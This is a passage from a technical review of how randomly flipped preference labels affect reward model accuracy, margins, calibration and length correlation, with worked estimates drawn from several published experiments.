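The next table shows the share of above-chance accuracy that remains in each experiment. Each column covers two flip rates. The lower rate applies to the results of Wu and of Shen and colleagues, and the higher rate applies to those of Afsharrad and colleagues. The first row shows a straight-line fall from clean accuracy to chance at 50%.

| Experiment and test pairs | Clean accuracy | 10–12.5% flipped | 20–25% flipped | 30–37.5% flipped | 50% flipped |
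|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | – | 80–75% | 60–50% | 40–25% | 0% |
| Wu, HH-RLHF | 67.4% (inferred) | 95% | 86% | 74% | 0% |
| Shen and colleagues, median of 16 | 70% (assumed) | – | – | 75% | – |
| Afsharrad and colleagues, RewardBench | 84.3% | 89% | 75% | 65% | 9% |
| Afsharrad and colleagues, RM-Bench | 65.4% | 101% | 84% | 63% | −31% |

The straight line shows how accuracy would fall for a model that doesn't average over labels, such as one that judges each new pair by copying the label of the most similar training pair. Each flip would reverse the predictions that depended on it, and above-chance accuracy would shrink by a factor of exactly 1 − 2η. Every measured curve in the table lies well above this line until the flip rate reaches 50%, so the models pool evidence from many pairs.

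At a flip rate of 25 to 30%, the typical model keeps about three quarters of its above-chance accuracy, even though the models range from 86 million to 8 billion parameters and the datasets from under 9,000 to over 160,000 pairs. Some of this agreement between experiments may be luck, since the figure for Shen and colleagues depends on an assumed starting accuracy and the benchmarks differ in difficulty.

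Llama2-7B was an exception to the median result, retaining 78.9% of its accuracy on HH-RLHF. Unless it scored above 77% on clean labels, it fell below the straight line, meaning it did worse than a model that copies labels one at a time.

### Does the effective sample size rule hold?

According to the rule derived earlier, training on labels with flip rate η should be equivalent to training on a share (1 − 2η)² of the data with clean labels. Predicting the loss in accuracy also requires an estimate of how much accuracy a model gains when the dataset doubles. Shen and colleagues cite a 2020 estimate by Stiennon and colleagues of about 1.1 points per doubling for a dataset of text summaries, up to 65,000 pairs. A flip rate of 30% is equivalent to halving the dataset 2.64 times, so the predicted loss is 2.64 × 1.1, or about 2.9 points.

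| Flip rate | Equivalent number of halvings | Predicted loss at 1.1 points per halving | Predicted loss at 1.7 points per halving | Loss measured by Wu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 1.47 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 2.64 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 40% | 4.64 | 5.1 | 7.9 | not tested |
| 45% | 6.64 | 7.3 | 11.3 | not tested |

With the summarisation figure, the rule underestimates Wu's losses by about a third when 20% and 30% of labels are flipped. With 1.7 points per halving, it matches those losses almost exactly and overestimates the loss at 10% by 0.2 points. The rule therefore gets the shape of the curve right, but because the 1.7 was fitted to Wu's data, the match proves little unless other evidence supports that value.

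Shen and colleagues found that models trained on only 10 to 25% of HH-RLHF reach 95% of the accuracy they get from the full dataset. For a model that scores 67.4%, the missing 5% is 3.4 points. Cutting the dataset to those shares takes 2 to 3.3 halvings, so the model loses an average of 1.0 to 1.7 points per halving. Wu's figure for DeBERTa is at the top of that range, which makes sense because Shen and colleagues found that larger models gain less from extra data, and DeBERTa is smaller than any of theirs.

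A second check uses SafeRLHF, where accuracy rises by 2.4 to 4.7% per doubling, depending on the model. If these are percentage points, the rule predicts a loss of 6.3 to 12.4 points at a flip rate of 30%. If clean accuracy was 75%, the measured loss is 4.2 to 11.3 points, so the prediction is somewhat too high but about the right size.

The rule is worse at predicting which dataset will lose more accuracy from flips. A flip rate of 30% leaves the equivalent of 16% of the data, which should be enough for models trained on HH-RLHF to keep about 95% of their accuracy. SafeRLHF is less redundant, and models trained on it need at least half the data to keep that much, so they should lose more accuracy. Yet three of the four models lost more on HH-RLHF. The exception is Llama2-7B-chat, which Meta had already trained with RLHF on part of HH-RLHF, and that earlier exposure to the unflipped labels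 may have reduced its losses. A shortage of data doesn't explain the larger losses on HH-RLHF, and Wu's smaller losses on the same dataset suggest that the training procedure may be involved.

The rule accounts for the flat RewardBench curves. Shen and colleagues found that more training data often fails to improve RewardBench scores and sometimes lowers them, and that 10,000 pairs, or 10% of a dataset, is enough. If a model can lose 90% of its data without harm, the rule implies that it can also tolerate flip rates up to 34%, the point at which (1 − 2η)² falls to 10%. That is close to the 30 to 40% at which Shen and colleagues see scores begin to fall. A flat curve on such a benchmark suggests that the model had more data than the test required. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, where additional data does help, flips lower accuracy.

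HelpSteer2 is a rougher test of the theory, which suggests that accuracy should collapse at lower flip rates when the dataset is small. It has about a twentieth as many pairs as HH-RLHF. With 75% of its labels redrawn, the effective sample is about 540 pairs, yet the model still scores 72.2% on RewardBench, and its accuracy doesn't collapse at a noticeably lower flip rate than Wu's. This isn't strong evidence against the theory, because Llama-3.1-8B has nearly a hundred times as many parameters as DeBERTa and had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions. It may have needed only a few hundred labels to learn which qualities the annotators preferred, because it could already recognise those qualities.

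*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* tests a different kind of noise, in which the errors fall mainly on close pairs. With a third of the labels wrong, the results still follow the trend seen without noise, although the fit is slightly worse. The paper's theory predicts the same trend for noisy labels, but only once there are more comparisons to learn from. This agrees with the idea that noise slows learning without lowering the accuracy a model can eventually reach. Because the error rate varies between pairs, the experiment can't confirm the factor (1 − 2η)² itself.

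### Between 30% and 50%

Wu's model loses almost three quarters of its above-chance accuracy between flip rates of 30% and 50%, but he tested no rates in between, so his results can't show whether the fall is steady or sudden. At a flip rate of 40%, a straight line between his last two points gives an accuracy of 56.5%, while the effective sample size rule, with a loss of 1.7 points per halving, gives 59.5%. A 3-point difference would be easy to detect with 8,552 test pairs, so a few more training runs could show which estimate is closer.

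The available evidence suggests that accuracy falls mostly at high flip rates. At an equivalent flip rate of 37.5%, the model trained by Afsharrad and colleagues still had more than 60% of its above-chance accuracy on both benchmarks, but it lost nearly all of what was left between 37.5% and 50%. Shen and colleagues likewise found that Chat and Safety scores held until about 40%.

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) compares reward models trained at flip rates of 0, 20 and 40% by how often the resulting chatbot beats its starting version, not by pairwise accuracy, so it doesn't show where accuracy stays flat or falls.

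*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Gao, Alon and Metzler that a 10% increase in flipping can lower performance by 30%. That figure is based on win rates, so it can't be plotted on an accuracy curve. Xu and colleagues designed their proposed method for flips whose probability depends on the pair, not for uniform ones.

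## How does noise already in the data change the reading?

Noise already in the data changes an accuracy curve in two ways. It raises the share of wrong labels in training, and it puts wrong labels in the test set, so some correct predictions are counted as mistakes.

### Errors in the training labels

Let e be the share of original labels that are wrong, and suppose for now that every pair is equally likely to have a wrong one. After flipping, a label is wrong if it was correct and the experimenter flipped it, or if it was already wrong and the experimenter left it alone. The total error rate is

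(1 − e)η + e(1 − η) = e + η(1 − 2e)

The total share of wrong labels is always lower than the sum of the existing noise and the flip rate, because flipping a wrong label corrects it, although Wu calls his flip rates "additive" to the existing noise. With e = 20% and η = 30%, the sum is 50%, but 38% of the training labels are wrong.

The preference signal shrinks by the factor (1 − 2e)(1 − 2η), which stays positive as long as both rates are below 50%. Baseline noise therefore doesn't change the flip rate at which accuracy reaches chance. But it leaves the model with less information before any flips are added, so accuracy should start to fall steeply at a lower flip rate.

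Baseline noise also makes the first injected flips less harmful. In the earlier example of a 95% preference, a label kept only 25% of its information about the margin at η = 10%. If existing errors have lowered that 95% to 75%, the same flip rate leaves the label with 57% of its remaining information. A noisy dataset can therefore produce a flatter curve at low flip rates than a clean one. A flat start is not good evidence that a dataset's labels are accurate, although Shen and colleagues suggest that better preference datasets can tolerate more label noise.

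### Errors in the test labels

A reward model gets credit on a test pair when its prediction and the label are both right, or when both are wrong. If its true accuracy is a, and its mistakes are unrelated to the errors in the labels, then

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If a fraction e of the test labels are wrong, a perfect model would score only 1 − e. Measured above-chance accuracy is 1 − 2e times the true figure, so errors in the test labels move the whole curve closer to 50%, by the same factor at every flip rate.

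Errors of this kind in the test labels therefore don't change the share of above-chance accuracy that remains after flipping. They do make accuracy drops in percentage points look smaller than they are, and retained accuracy look higher.

### HH-RLHF as an illustration

Nobody knows e for HH-RLHF, but how often people agree about its pairs gives a clue. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Anthropic had not filtered the crowdworkers by label quality, and it largely let them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

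If two people err independently and equally often, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

If the crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers were equally reliable, their 63% agreement implies an error rate of about 24.5%. Wu infers 10–15% from the same figure without showing how, but two equally reliable people with those error rates would agree on 75–82% of pairs. Crowdworkers could have erred that rarely only if the researchers were wrong on almost a third of the pairs, which seems unlikely. The 63% comes from a sample of 320 test pairs, so with sampling error alone, the error rate could be from about 20% to 30%.

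Other groups of annotators have agreed more often. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports agreement of 72.6% among the people who labelled its training data and 77.3% among a separate group. It also cites 73% among the researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' work on summaries. The participants in Wu's own study, however, agreed with the HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time.

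| People compared | Agreement | Error rate, if independent and equal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's separate group of labellers | 77.3% | 13.1% |
| Stiennon and colleagues' researchers | 73% | 16.1% |
| OpenAI's training labellers | 72.6% | 16.4% |
| Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers | 63% | 24.5% |
| Wu's participants and the HH-RLHF labels | 56.1% | 32.5% |

The last row probably overstates the errors in HH-RLHF, since Wu's 50 online participants may have been less careful than the original crowdworkers. If the original labels are wrong 24.5% of the time, his participants must have been wrong about roughly 38% of pairs.

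The next table applies both formulas to the accuracies inferred earlier for Wu's DeBERTa model, which were 67.4% without flips and 62.9% at a 30% flip rate. The middle row uses the midpoint of Wu's range for baseline noise.

| Assumed baseline error | Wrong training labels at η = 30% | Measured accuracy of a perfect model | DeBERTa's true accuracy, no flips | DeBERTa's true accuracy, η = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
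| 0% | 30% | 100% | 67.4% | 62.9% |
| 12.5% | 35% | 87.5% | 73.2% | 67.2% |
| 24.5% | 39.8% | 75.5% | 84.1% | 75.3% |

Under the last row's assumptions, DeBERTa is much better than its score suggests, and flipping 30% of the labels lowers its accuracy by almost 9 points instead of 4.5. Either way, the loss is 26% of its above-chance accuracy. Even before any labels are flipped, many of them are wrong. By the effective sample size rule, the 160,800 training pairs carry about as much information as 41,800 error-free ones.

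### Where the illustration fails

These figures are only an illustration, because real errors probably cluster on pairs whose responses are hard to tell apart, and HH-RLHF has many such pairs. Shen and colleagues found that the two responses in a pair are similar far more often in HH-RLHF than in UltraFeedback. Anthropic left out the pairs for which crowdworkers gave the weakest preference, but some difficult pairs evidently remain.

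When labeling errors cluster on close pairs, the same agreement rate implies a higher average error rate than if the errors were spread evenly. For example, if annotators err on 45% of close pairs, which make up half the dataset, and on 14.3% of the others, they would agree 63% of the time, but their average error rate would be about 30%.

Clustering also makes the conversion overestimate true accuracy, since a reward model is likely to struggle with the same pairs where label errors cluster. In this example, a model that correctly orders 97% of the clear pairs and 60% of the close ones would have a measured accuracy of 67.3%, almost the same as DeBERTa's. Its true accuracy would be 78.5%, not 84%.

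Some errors also follow a pattern that a model can learn. Anthropic notes that its crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work. A reward model trained on these labels may learn to favour such responses. The same crowdworkers labelled the test set, so this preference will count as correct there, and measured accuracy can be higher than true accuracy.

Finally, some disagreement isn't error. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) examined about 4,200 conversations from the part of HH-RLHF in which crowdworkers judged harmfulness. Anthropic deliberately gave them no definition of harm. In 43.7% of the conversations, the preferred response was harmful, and the crowdworker picked it because the alternative was worse. In another 44.5%, the preferred response was harmless only because the model had failed, for example by producing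 nonsense.

Two careful people can disagree about which of two harmful answers is worse, or about whether nonsense is better than a mildly harmful answer. When they do, there may be no correct label for a reward model to recover, in which case "true accuracy" has no clear meaning. The 43.7% isn't an estimate of how often people disagree, since one harmful answer can be obviously worse than another.

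### Flipping suspect labels back

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, tried to find the existing errors in HH-RLHF. They trained ten reward models, all based on Llama 2 7B, on the same pairs in different orders and averaged the ten reward margins for each pair. For about 25% of the training pairs the average was negative, which means the models on average scored the rejected response higher, even though they had trained on the opposite label.

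To check whether low margins indicate wrong labels, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to label the validation pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the original labels on 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest margins, 54.4% of the pairs with margins near zero, and 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest margins.

Wang and colleagues then sorted the training pairs by average margin, divided them into ten equal groups and trained a new reward model on each group. The models trained on the two groups with the lowest margins did worse than guessing on the validation set. Those trained on the next two groups were close to chance, and the rest did much better. When they flipped the labels in the two lowest groups and trained again, accuracy improved. They conclude that many of the original labels in these groups were wrong and that the pairs still contained useful information about people's preferences.

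The retraining results are weaker evidence for this than they look. Suppose longer responses are usually better, and the ten models learn to prefer them. The lowest group will then contain many pairs in which the shorter response won, including some in which it was better. A model trained only on those pairs will learn to prefer short responses and do worse than guessing on ordinary pairs, even if every label was correct. Flipping the labels will teach the model to prefer longer responses and raise its accuracy. The GPT-4 comparison is better evidence because GPT-4 didn't learn from these labels in the experiment, though it may share some of the reward models' biases.

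The 25% of pairs with negative margins is also not an estimate of e, although it is close to 24.5%. When a model and a label disagree, either one may be wrong. With a baseline error of 24.5% and a true accuracy of 84.1%, a reward model would disagree with 32.6% of the test labels, and the label would be wrong in only 63% of those cases. Flipping every label the model disagrees with would therefore introduce many new errors. Flipping only those with the most negative margins is safer, and in further experiments Wang and colleagues flipped the lowest 10%.

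Wang and colleagues also show how errors in the test labels can distort a comparison between models. On the original validation set, the reward model trained on unaltered labels beat the ones trained with corrected or softened labels. Its accuracy fluctuated much more on the pairs that GPT-4 had relabelled, and on those where GPT-4 and the original annotators agreed. They attribute its lead on the original set to fitting the noise. If they are right, a test set with no added flips can favour a model that has learned the annotators' mistakes.

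### A simulation with a known reward

Researchers can avoid errors in the test labels by running a simulation in which they choose the true reward themselves. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* describes a simulation where each prompt is a list of ten random numbers and has only two responses. A formula based on sine functions gives one response a reward between −2 and 2, and the other response gets the negative of that reward. The researchers drew labels for 16,384 training pairs from the Bradley-Terry model, so even the original labels were sometimes wrong. At the largest possible reward gap, 4 points, a label is correct 98% of the time.

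They added noise by replacing the probability behind the label in 10% to 80% of the pairs with a random value between 40% and 60%. The new probability doesn't depend on which response is better, so on average these labels are right half the time. This is close to replacing the labels at random, and the highest noise level corresponds to a flip rate of about 40%.

The researchers then trained a small neural network and measured its regret, the average true reward lost by choosing the response the network scores higher instead of the one that is really better. As they added noise, regret rose and became more variable. They found the same pattern with two other reward formulas and with labels drawn from a different model of choice.

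Errors in the test labels can't explain this result, because regret depends only on the true rewards. But the result can't be plotted on an accuracy curve, because regret weights each mistake by how much true reward it loses. Confusing two nearly equal responses adds little regret but counts as a full error in pairwise accuracy.

### Which labels are wrong matters

In Wu's experiment with targeted flips, flipping the labels of the 30% of pairs with the lowest reward margins did far more damage than flipping those of the 30% with the highest. For DeBERTa, the low-margin flips changed the predicted preference on 40% of test pairs, almost as many as the 44% for uniform flips at η = 50%. The high-margin flips changed 23%, close to the 20% for uniform flips at η = 30%.

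These results are hard to interpret because Wu doesn't say which model produced the margins or whether "lowest" means closest to zero or most negative. Reversing the pairs with margins closest to zero should matter little, so the damage is surprising if that is what he did. If he reversed the pairs with the most negative margins, he flipped the same kind of label as Wang and colleagues, who found that doing so helped.

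The mild effect of reversing the high-margin pairs is just as puzzling. The gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to a pair's score difference is equal in size to the probability that the model gives to the response the label rejects. For a pair with a margin of 3, that is 0.05 if the label is right and 0.95 if it has been reversed. Reversed high-margin pairs should therefore do the most harm. An accidentally inverted ranking would produce the pattern Wu reports, although nothing in his paper indicates that this happened. The experiment needs repeating with documented margins before anyone uses it to judge which errors are worst.

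Even if the results hold up, they don't describe ordinary annotators, who get some, but not all, close pairs wrong. If annotators guess only on close pairs, most labels on clear pairs stay correct, and accuracy may fall less than it would under uniform flips at the same error rate. Mistakes that a reward model can learn, such as the preference for faulty web addresses, may lower accuracy further, and a test set labelled by the same people would hide part of that fall.

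## What changes in the reward model while accuracy looks stable?

Pairwise accuracy depends only on the sign of the reward margin, so halving every score would leave accuracy unchanged. But a margin of 2, which means 88% confidence in the preferred response, would become 1, and the confidence would fall to 73%.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how large the model's mistakes are. Afsharrad and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry model on HelpSteer2 without adding noise and looked at the 433 RewardBench pairs it got wrong. On average, it scored the worse response 3.8 points higher, which corresponds to 98% confidence in the wrong answer.

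The reward model's margins can shrink a long way before its accuracy falls, because scaling all the scores down by the same factor doesn't change their ranking. But sampling error doesn't shrink with the margins, so it can reverse more of the rankings as they get smaller. An error of 0.3 can reverse a margin of 0.2 but not a margin of 1.

### The flip rate at which the margin halves

Wu measured the mean reward margin on the test pairs and estimated the flip rate at which it falls to half its clean value. His estimates are 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma-2-2B. He got them by fitting an S-shaped curve to the measurements for each seed and averaging the results:

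mean margin at η = m₀ / (1 + e^(k(η − h)))

Here m₀ is the mean margin without flips, k sets how steeply the curve falls, and h is the flip rate at which the curve reaches half of m₀. Wu fixed m₀ at the measured value and fitted k and h.

The fit uses five flip rates, none between 30% and 50%. Gemma's estimate falls in that gap, so it depends on the assumed shape of the curve. That shape is doubtful because the curve falls slowly at first and fastest at h, whereas the theory predicts a straight line for weak preferences and a curve that is steepest at the start for strong ones. The formula's denominator is also always greater than 1, so when η is zero the curve is below m₀, the clean measurement that sets its height.

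The theory also predicts where the halving should occur in a calibrated model, meaning one whose probabilities match the labels it trained on. Suppose 90% of clean labels favour response A. The odds are 9 to 1 and the ideal margin is log 9. Half of that is log 3, which corresponds to odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. Flips bring 90% down to 75% when η = 18.75%. The same calculation for other preferences gives:

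| Clean labels favouring A | Ideal margin without flips | Flip rate at which it halves |
|---|---|---|
| just over 50% | near 0 | 25% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 23.9% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 22.2% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 18.8% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 15.2% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 8.3% |

Flipping 25% of the labels at random at least halves the margin on every pair, however weak the preference. The mean margin over any mixture of pairs therefore falls by at least half too.

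DeBERTa's mean margin halves at a flip rate of 16.3%, which the theory predicts if about 94% of labels agree on each pair. That level of agreement is far too high for HH-RLHF as a whole, but the mean margin depends mostly on the pairs with strong preferences. If 40% of pairs had 94% agreement and the rest were evenly split, the ideal model's accuracy would be 67.6%, close to the 67.4% inferred for DeBERTa. Overconfidence in the model trained on unflipped labels would also explain an early halving, because its margins would start out too large.

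Gemma's 32.6% is harder to explain because it is above the theoretical maximum. Fitting the S-shaped formula by least squares to the straight line for weak preferences, at Wu's five flip rates, gives a halving point of about 25%, so the formula alone does not account for Gemma's result. With only three seeds, an unusual run could have shifted the average.

Otherwise, Gemma was probably not calibrated in the sense the theory requires. The halving point rises if the clean model's margins are smaller than its labels justify, or if the noisy models' margins are larger. Wu trained Gemma for one epoch at half DeBERTa's learning rate, which may have kept the clean model's margins from growing fully, though it should have limited the noisy models' margins too. Memorising individual labels could inflate the noisy models' margins, but one epoch gives little opportunity for that. Wu suggests that model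 capacity is responsible. Comparing each model's probabilities with held-out labels flipped at the same rate as its training labels would show whether calibration is the problem.

### Which predictions change

Wu also counted the test pairs on which a noisy model and the clean model prefer different responses. The two models disagree on 11.3% of pairs at a flip rate of 10%, 20.4% at 30% and 43.7% at 50%. At the 10% flip rate, accuracy drops by only 0.9 points, less than a twelfth of the disagreement rate.

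Both figures can be right because pairs that change from correct to incorrect and pairs that change from incorrect to correct offset each other in the accuracy. When two models disagree on a pair, exactly one matches the test label, so the accuracy drop and the disagreement rate together give the number of changes in each direction, assuming both figures come from DeBERTa.

| Flip rate | Pairs with a changed prediction | Correct before, wrong after | Wrong before, correct after |
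|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.3% | 6.1% | 5.2% |
| 30% | 20.4% | 12.4% | 8.0% |
| 50% | 43.7% | 30.6% | 13.1% |

At a 10% flip rate, of the 8,552 test pairs, the noisy model gets about 520 wrong that the clean model got right, and about 445 right that the clean model got wrong. A developer who looks only at accuracy sees just the net loss of about 77 pairs.

Some of those changes would happen without any flips, because two models trained on the same clean labels with different seeds also disagree on some pairs, especially those with small margins. Their disagreement rate is the right baseline for the 11.3%. Without that baseline, the 11.3% is an upper limit on how much the flips changed.

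At a flip rate of 50%, the noisy model disagrees with the clean one on slightly fewer than half the pairs, where half would be expected because its labels carry no information. This may be because both models score longer responses higher, or because they started from the same weights, if Wu compared runs with the same seed.

### Loss of confidence

With no flipped labels, the reward model made correct predictions with high confidence on 39.0% of Wu's test pairs. At a flip rate of 50%, it did so on almost none, and confident wrong predictions were no more common. Wu concludes that the model loses confidence overall and does not learn reversed preferences.

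Uniform flips should have this effect because, according to the theory, a calibrated model trained at η = 30% should never be more than 70% confident, even about a pair on which all annotators agree. Wrong labels that share a learnable pattern could produce confident mistakes, but Wu's flips are random, so they don't test this.

The probabilities that Shen and colleagues measured on RewardBench also cluster around 50% as the flip rate rises, for every model and dataset they tried. This happened at lower flip rates for models trained on HH-RLHF and LMSYS, and Shen and colleagues suggest that HH-RLHF may contain more baseline noise. That is plausible, since existing label errors would leave the model's probabilities closer to 50% before any labels are flipped. But accuracy does not necessarily fall faster when confidence does. At a flip rate of 30%, Llama2-7B retained 94.6% of its held-out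 accuracy on LMSYS and 93.3% on UltraFeedback, where its confidence fell more slowly.

### Why calibration can improve

The expected calibration error measures how far a model's probabilities are from observed frequencies. As *RewardUQ* (2026) explains, researchers don't know the true probability for each pair, so they group predictions into bins and compare averages:

calibration error = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |observed frequency − average predicted probability|

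If a model assigns 90% confidence to its choice on every pair in a bin and is correct on 75% of them, the gap for that bin is 0.15. An equal gap in the other direction counts the same, so the total doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

If preference data always lists the preferred response first, every recorded outcome is a win for the first response, and any predicted probability below 100% looks like an error. Shen and colleagues therefore enter each pair twice, once in each order, and record whether the first response was the preferred one.

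With this method, they report that flipping 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback more than halves the trained model's calibration error on RewardBench pairs, from 0.183 to 0.086.

A reward model can have a low calibration error even if it can't identify the better response. A model that predicts a 50% chance of winning for each response in every pair has an error of zero under this method, because each pair appears in both orders and the first response wins half the time. As the flip rate approaches 50%, the reward model's predictions move toward 50% as well.

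If the clean model had been well calibrated, flips would have worsened its calibration. For pairs on which 90% of clean labels favour A, an ideal model trained at η = 30% predicts 66%, the share in its training data, so it is underconfident by 24 points on an unflipped test set. The calibration improvement that Shen and colleagues found therefore suggests that their clean model was overconfident and that the flips offset this by shrinking its margins. Dividing all the scores by a suitable constant would also reduce overconfidence, without changing the ranking of any pair.

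Calibration and accuracy can also improve together. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), the baseline model scores 69.6% on RewardBench with a calibration error of 26.7%, and the best of the new models scores 90.9% with an error of 5.2%. That paper groups scores into quality tiers before computing the error, so its values aren't comparable with Shen and colleagues' figures. Still, the improvement shows that a falling calibration error can accompany a better model as well as a worse one. The Bradley-Terry loss on held-out pairs is a safer single measure. A model that assigns 50% to every pair gets a loss of 0.69, and to do much better it has to both distinguish good responses from bad ones and be well calibrated.

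### A stronger link with length

Wu computed 13 surface features, such as length and punctuation, for all 17,104 responses in the test set and correlated them with the scores. The clean model tends to give longer responses higher scores, with a correlation of 0.16. The correlation rises to 0.22 at flip rates of 10% and 20%, and to 0.29 at 30%. At 30%, length accounts for about 8% of the variation in scores, compared with under 3% in the clean model.

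The effective sample size rule suggests an explanation. As flips reduce the information in the data, the model would first lose subtler signals, such as factual accuracy, and depend more on length, which is easy to detect and partly related to quality. Wu's correlations fit this explanation but don't test it directly.

The correlations between reward and length also pool responses to different prompts, although only score differences within a prompt matter. If a model gives higher scores to every response when the prompt calls for a long answer, the pooled correlation rises without affecting any comparison. Correlating the reward margin in each pair with the difference in length between the two responses would avoid this.

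At a flip rate of 50%, the ordinary correlation between score and length drops back to 0.15, while the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the scores, is at its highest. Wu attributes the drop to the scores shrinking toward zero. That can't be the whole reason, because shrinking all scores by the same factor leaves a correlation unchanged. A curved relationship between length and score, or a few extremely long responses, could explain why the two measures differ.

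Wu concludes that a model trained on pure noise (a 50% flip rate) orders responses by length. That may be true, but if the symmetry argument from the theory applies, such a model should be as likely to favour short responses as long ones. Judging by the number of responses, Wu probably used one model per flip rate for this analysis. If so, chance could explain whether the model trained at 50% favoured long or short responses.

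A link between reward and response length does not by itself indicate flipped labels. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models without injecting any flips. They still found problems with length, overconfidence and sycophancy (a preference for responses that agree with the user).

### Can statistical tests detect the flips?

Wu compared several ways of detecting that a model had trained on flipped labels. All of them need a clean model for comparison.

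| Method | Models needed | Result at η = 10% | Result at η = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in accuracy | one clean, one noisy | 0.9 points | 17.4 points |
| McNemar's test on correct and wrong predictions | one clean, one noisy | significant in 64% of comparisons | significant in 100% |
| Effect size of the change in margin | one clean, one noisy | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Two-sample test on predicted preferences | five clean, five noisy | statistic of 97.3, p < 0.01 | statistic of 1,988.9, p < 0.01 |

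When 10% of labels are flipped, McNemar's test does not always detect the change in accuracy, because the predictions that go from right to wrong and those that go from wrong to right nearly cancel. If flips had no effect on accuracy, the roughly 970 changed predictions would split about evenly between the two directions, with a typical difference of about 31. The observed difference of 77 is about 2.5 times that, which is enough for significance in an average comparison but not in every one.

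A paired t-test on the margins can detect a change that barely shows up in accuracy. Wu subtracted the noisy model's margin from the clean model's on each test pair, then divided the mean of these differences by their standard deviation. At a flip rate of 10%, this paired effect size is 0.36, which with 8,552 pairs puts the mean difference about 33 standard errors from zero.

The effect size, however, is a poor measure of damage. It rises only from 0.44 to 0.45 between flip rates of 30% and 50%, even though the model loses all the information about preferences it still had. If flips shrink every margin by the same factor, the mean difference and its standard deviation both grow in proportion to the shrinkage, so their ratio, the effect size, stays the same.

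*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the two-sample test, which checks whether two sources of comparisons have the same probability of preferring each item in a pair. Wu takes one answer per test pair from each trained model, so five seeds provide five answers from the clean models and five from the noisy ones. The test uses only the predicted preferences, so unlike McNemar's test, it doesn't require knowing which response is really better.

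Rastogi and colleagues prove that comparing two sources' preferences requires more than one answer per pair from each source, unless the researcher makes assumptions about how preferences behave. For example, two sources that answer every question by tossing a coin agree about half the time, and so do two sources with firm but unrelated opinions on every pair. With a single answer per pair, the two cases look identical. Repeating the questions separates them, because sources with firm opinions give the same answers again.

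Rastogi and colleagues assume that all the answers are independent. But a single reward model's predictions on different pairs come from the same weights, so they are not independent, and the test may find differences too readily. Running it on two groups of clean models would show how often it gives a false positive. The paired t-test needs the same check, since any difference in the scale of two models' scores can make its result significant.

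These tests require a model trained on clean labels, so a developer with a dataset of unknown quality can't use them directly. The model's own scores aren't a reliable warning either. Wu used the model trained at a 50% flip rate to pick the best of several responses. Its picks were no better than random, but the scores it gave them kept rising as the number of responses increased.

*Reward Auditor* (2025) may offer a more practical approach. It tests whether a reward model's confidence distribution gets worse under realistic perturbations, and reports the effect's size and statistical significance. This can reveal where a model is fragile, but fragility can have many causes, so a developer could not tell from the result how many training labels were wrong.

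## Do larger reward models tolerate more flipped labels?

Nobody has shown that larger reward models tolerate more flipped labels than smaller ones. Wu's 2-billion-parameter model held its reward margin better than his 86-million-parameter model, but in Shen and colleagues' experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model lost more accuracy than models a seventh and a twentieth of its size. The models in both comparisons differ in much more than size.

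There are theoretical reasons to expect either answer. A larger language model has usually learned more about text before reward training begins, so it should need fewer pairs to learn what annotators prefer. Flipping labels has an effect like shrinking the dataset, so a model that needs less data should lose less accuracy. Shen and colleagues found some evidence that larger models need less data, since their larger models gained less from extra data on all four datasets. They also compared models trained only on pairs with clearly different responses to models trained on the same number of random pairs. The clearer pairs often made the 350-million-parameter model more accurate but made little difference to models with a billion parameters or more.

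However, a larger network can fit individual labels more easily, including the wrong ones. The Bradley-Terry loss encourages this because it changes the model most on pairs where the model strongly favours the response that the label rejects. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* points out that mislabelled pairs often fall into this group. A large model that quickly becomes confident about the true preferences is therefore pushed harder to memorise the mislabelled pairs, and has more capacity to do so. How many it memorises depends partly on the number of epochs.

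### Four models on four datasets

Shen and colleagues report retained accuracy on held-out pairs when 30% of the training labels are flipped. The last column averages their four figures for each model.

| Model | Parameters | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M | 350 million | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% | 92.8% |
| TinyLlama-1B | 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
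| Llama2-7B | 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% | 87.9% |
| Llama2-7B-chat | 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% | 92.4% |

Larger reward models do not consistently tolerate more flipped labels. TinyLlama-1B retains more of its accuracy than OPT-350M on every dataset, by 0.4 to 1.8 points, but Llama2-7B retains less than both on every dataset. On UltraFeedback and LMSYS, the best and worst models are only 2 to 3 points apart, and different random seeds might change their order. Llama2-7B trails OPT-350M by 9.7 points on HH-RLHF and 7.7 on SafeRLHF, and these gaps are harder to attribute to chance.

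On RewardBench, the four models don't differ clearly in how many flipped labels they tolerate. Shen and colleagues describe all four models' scores as relatively stable until 30% of labels are flipped.

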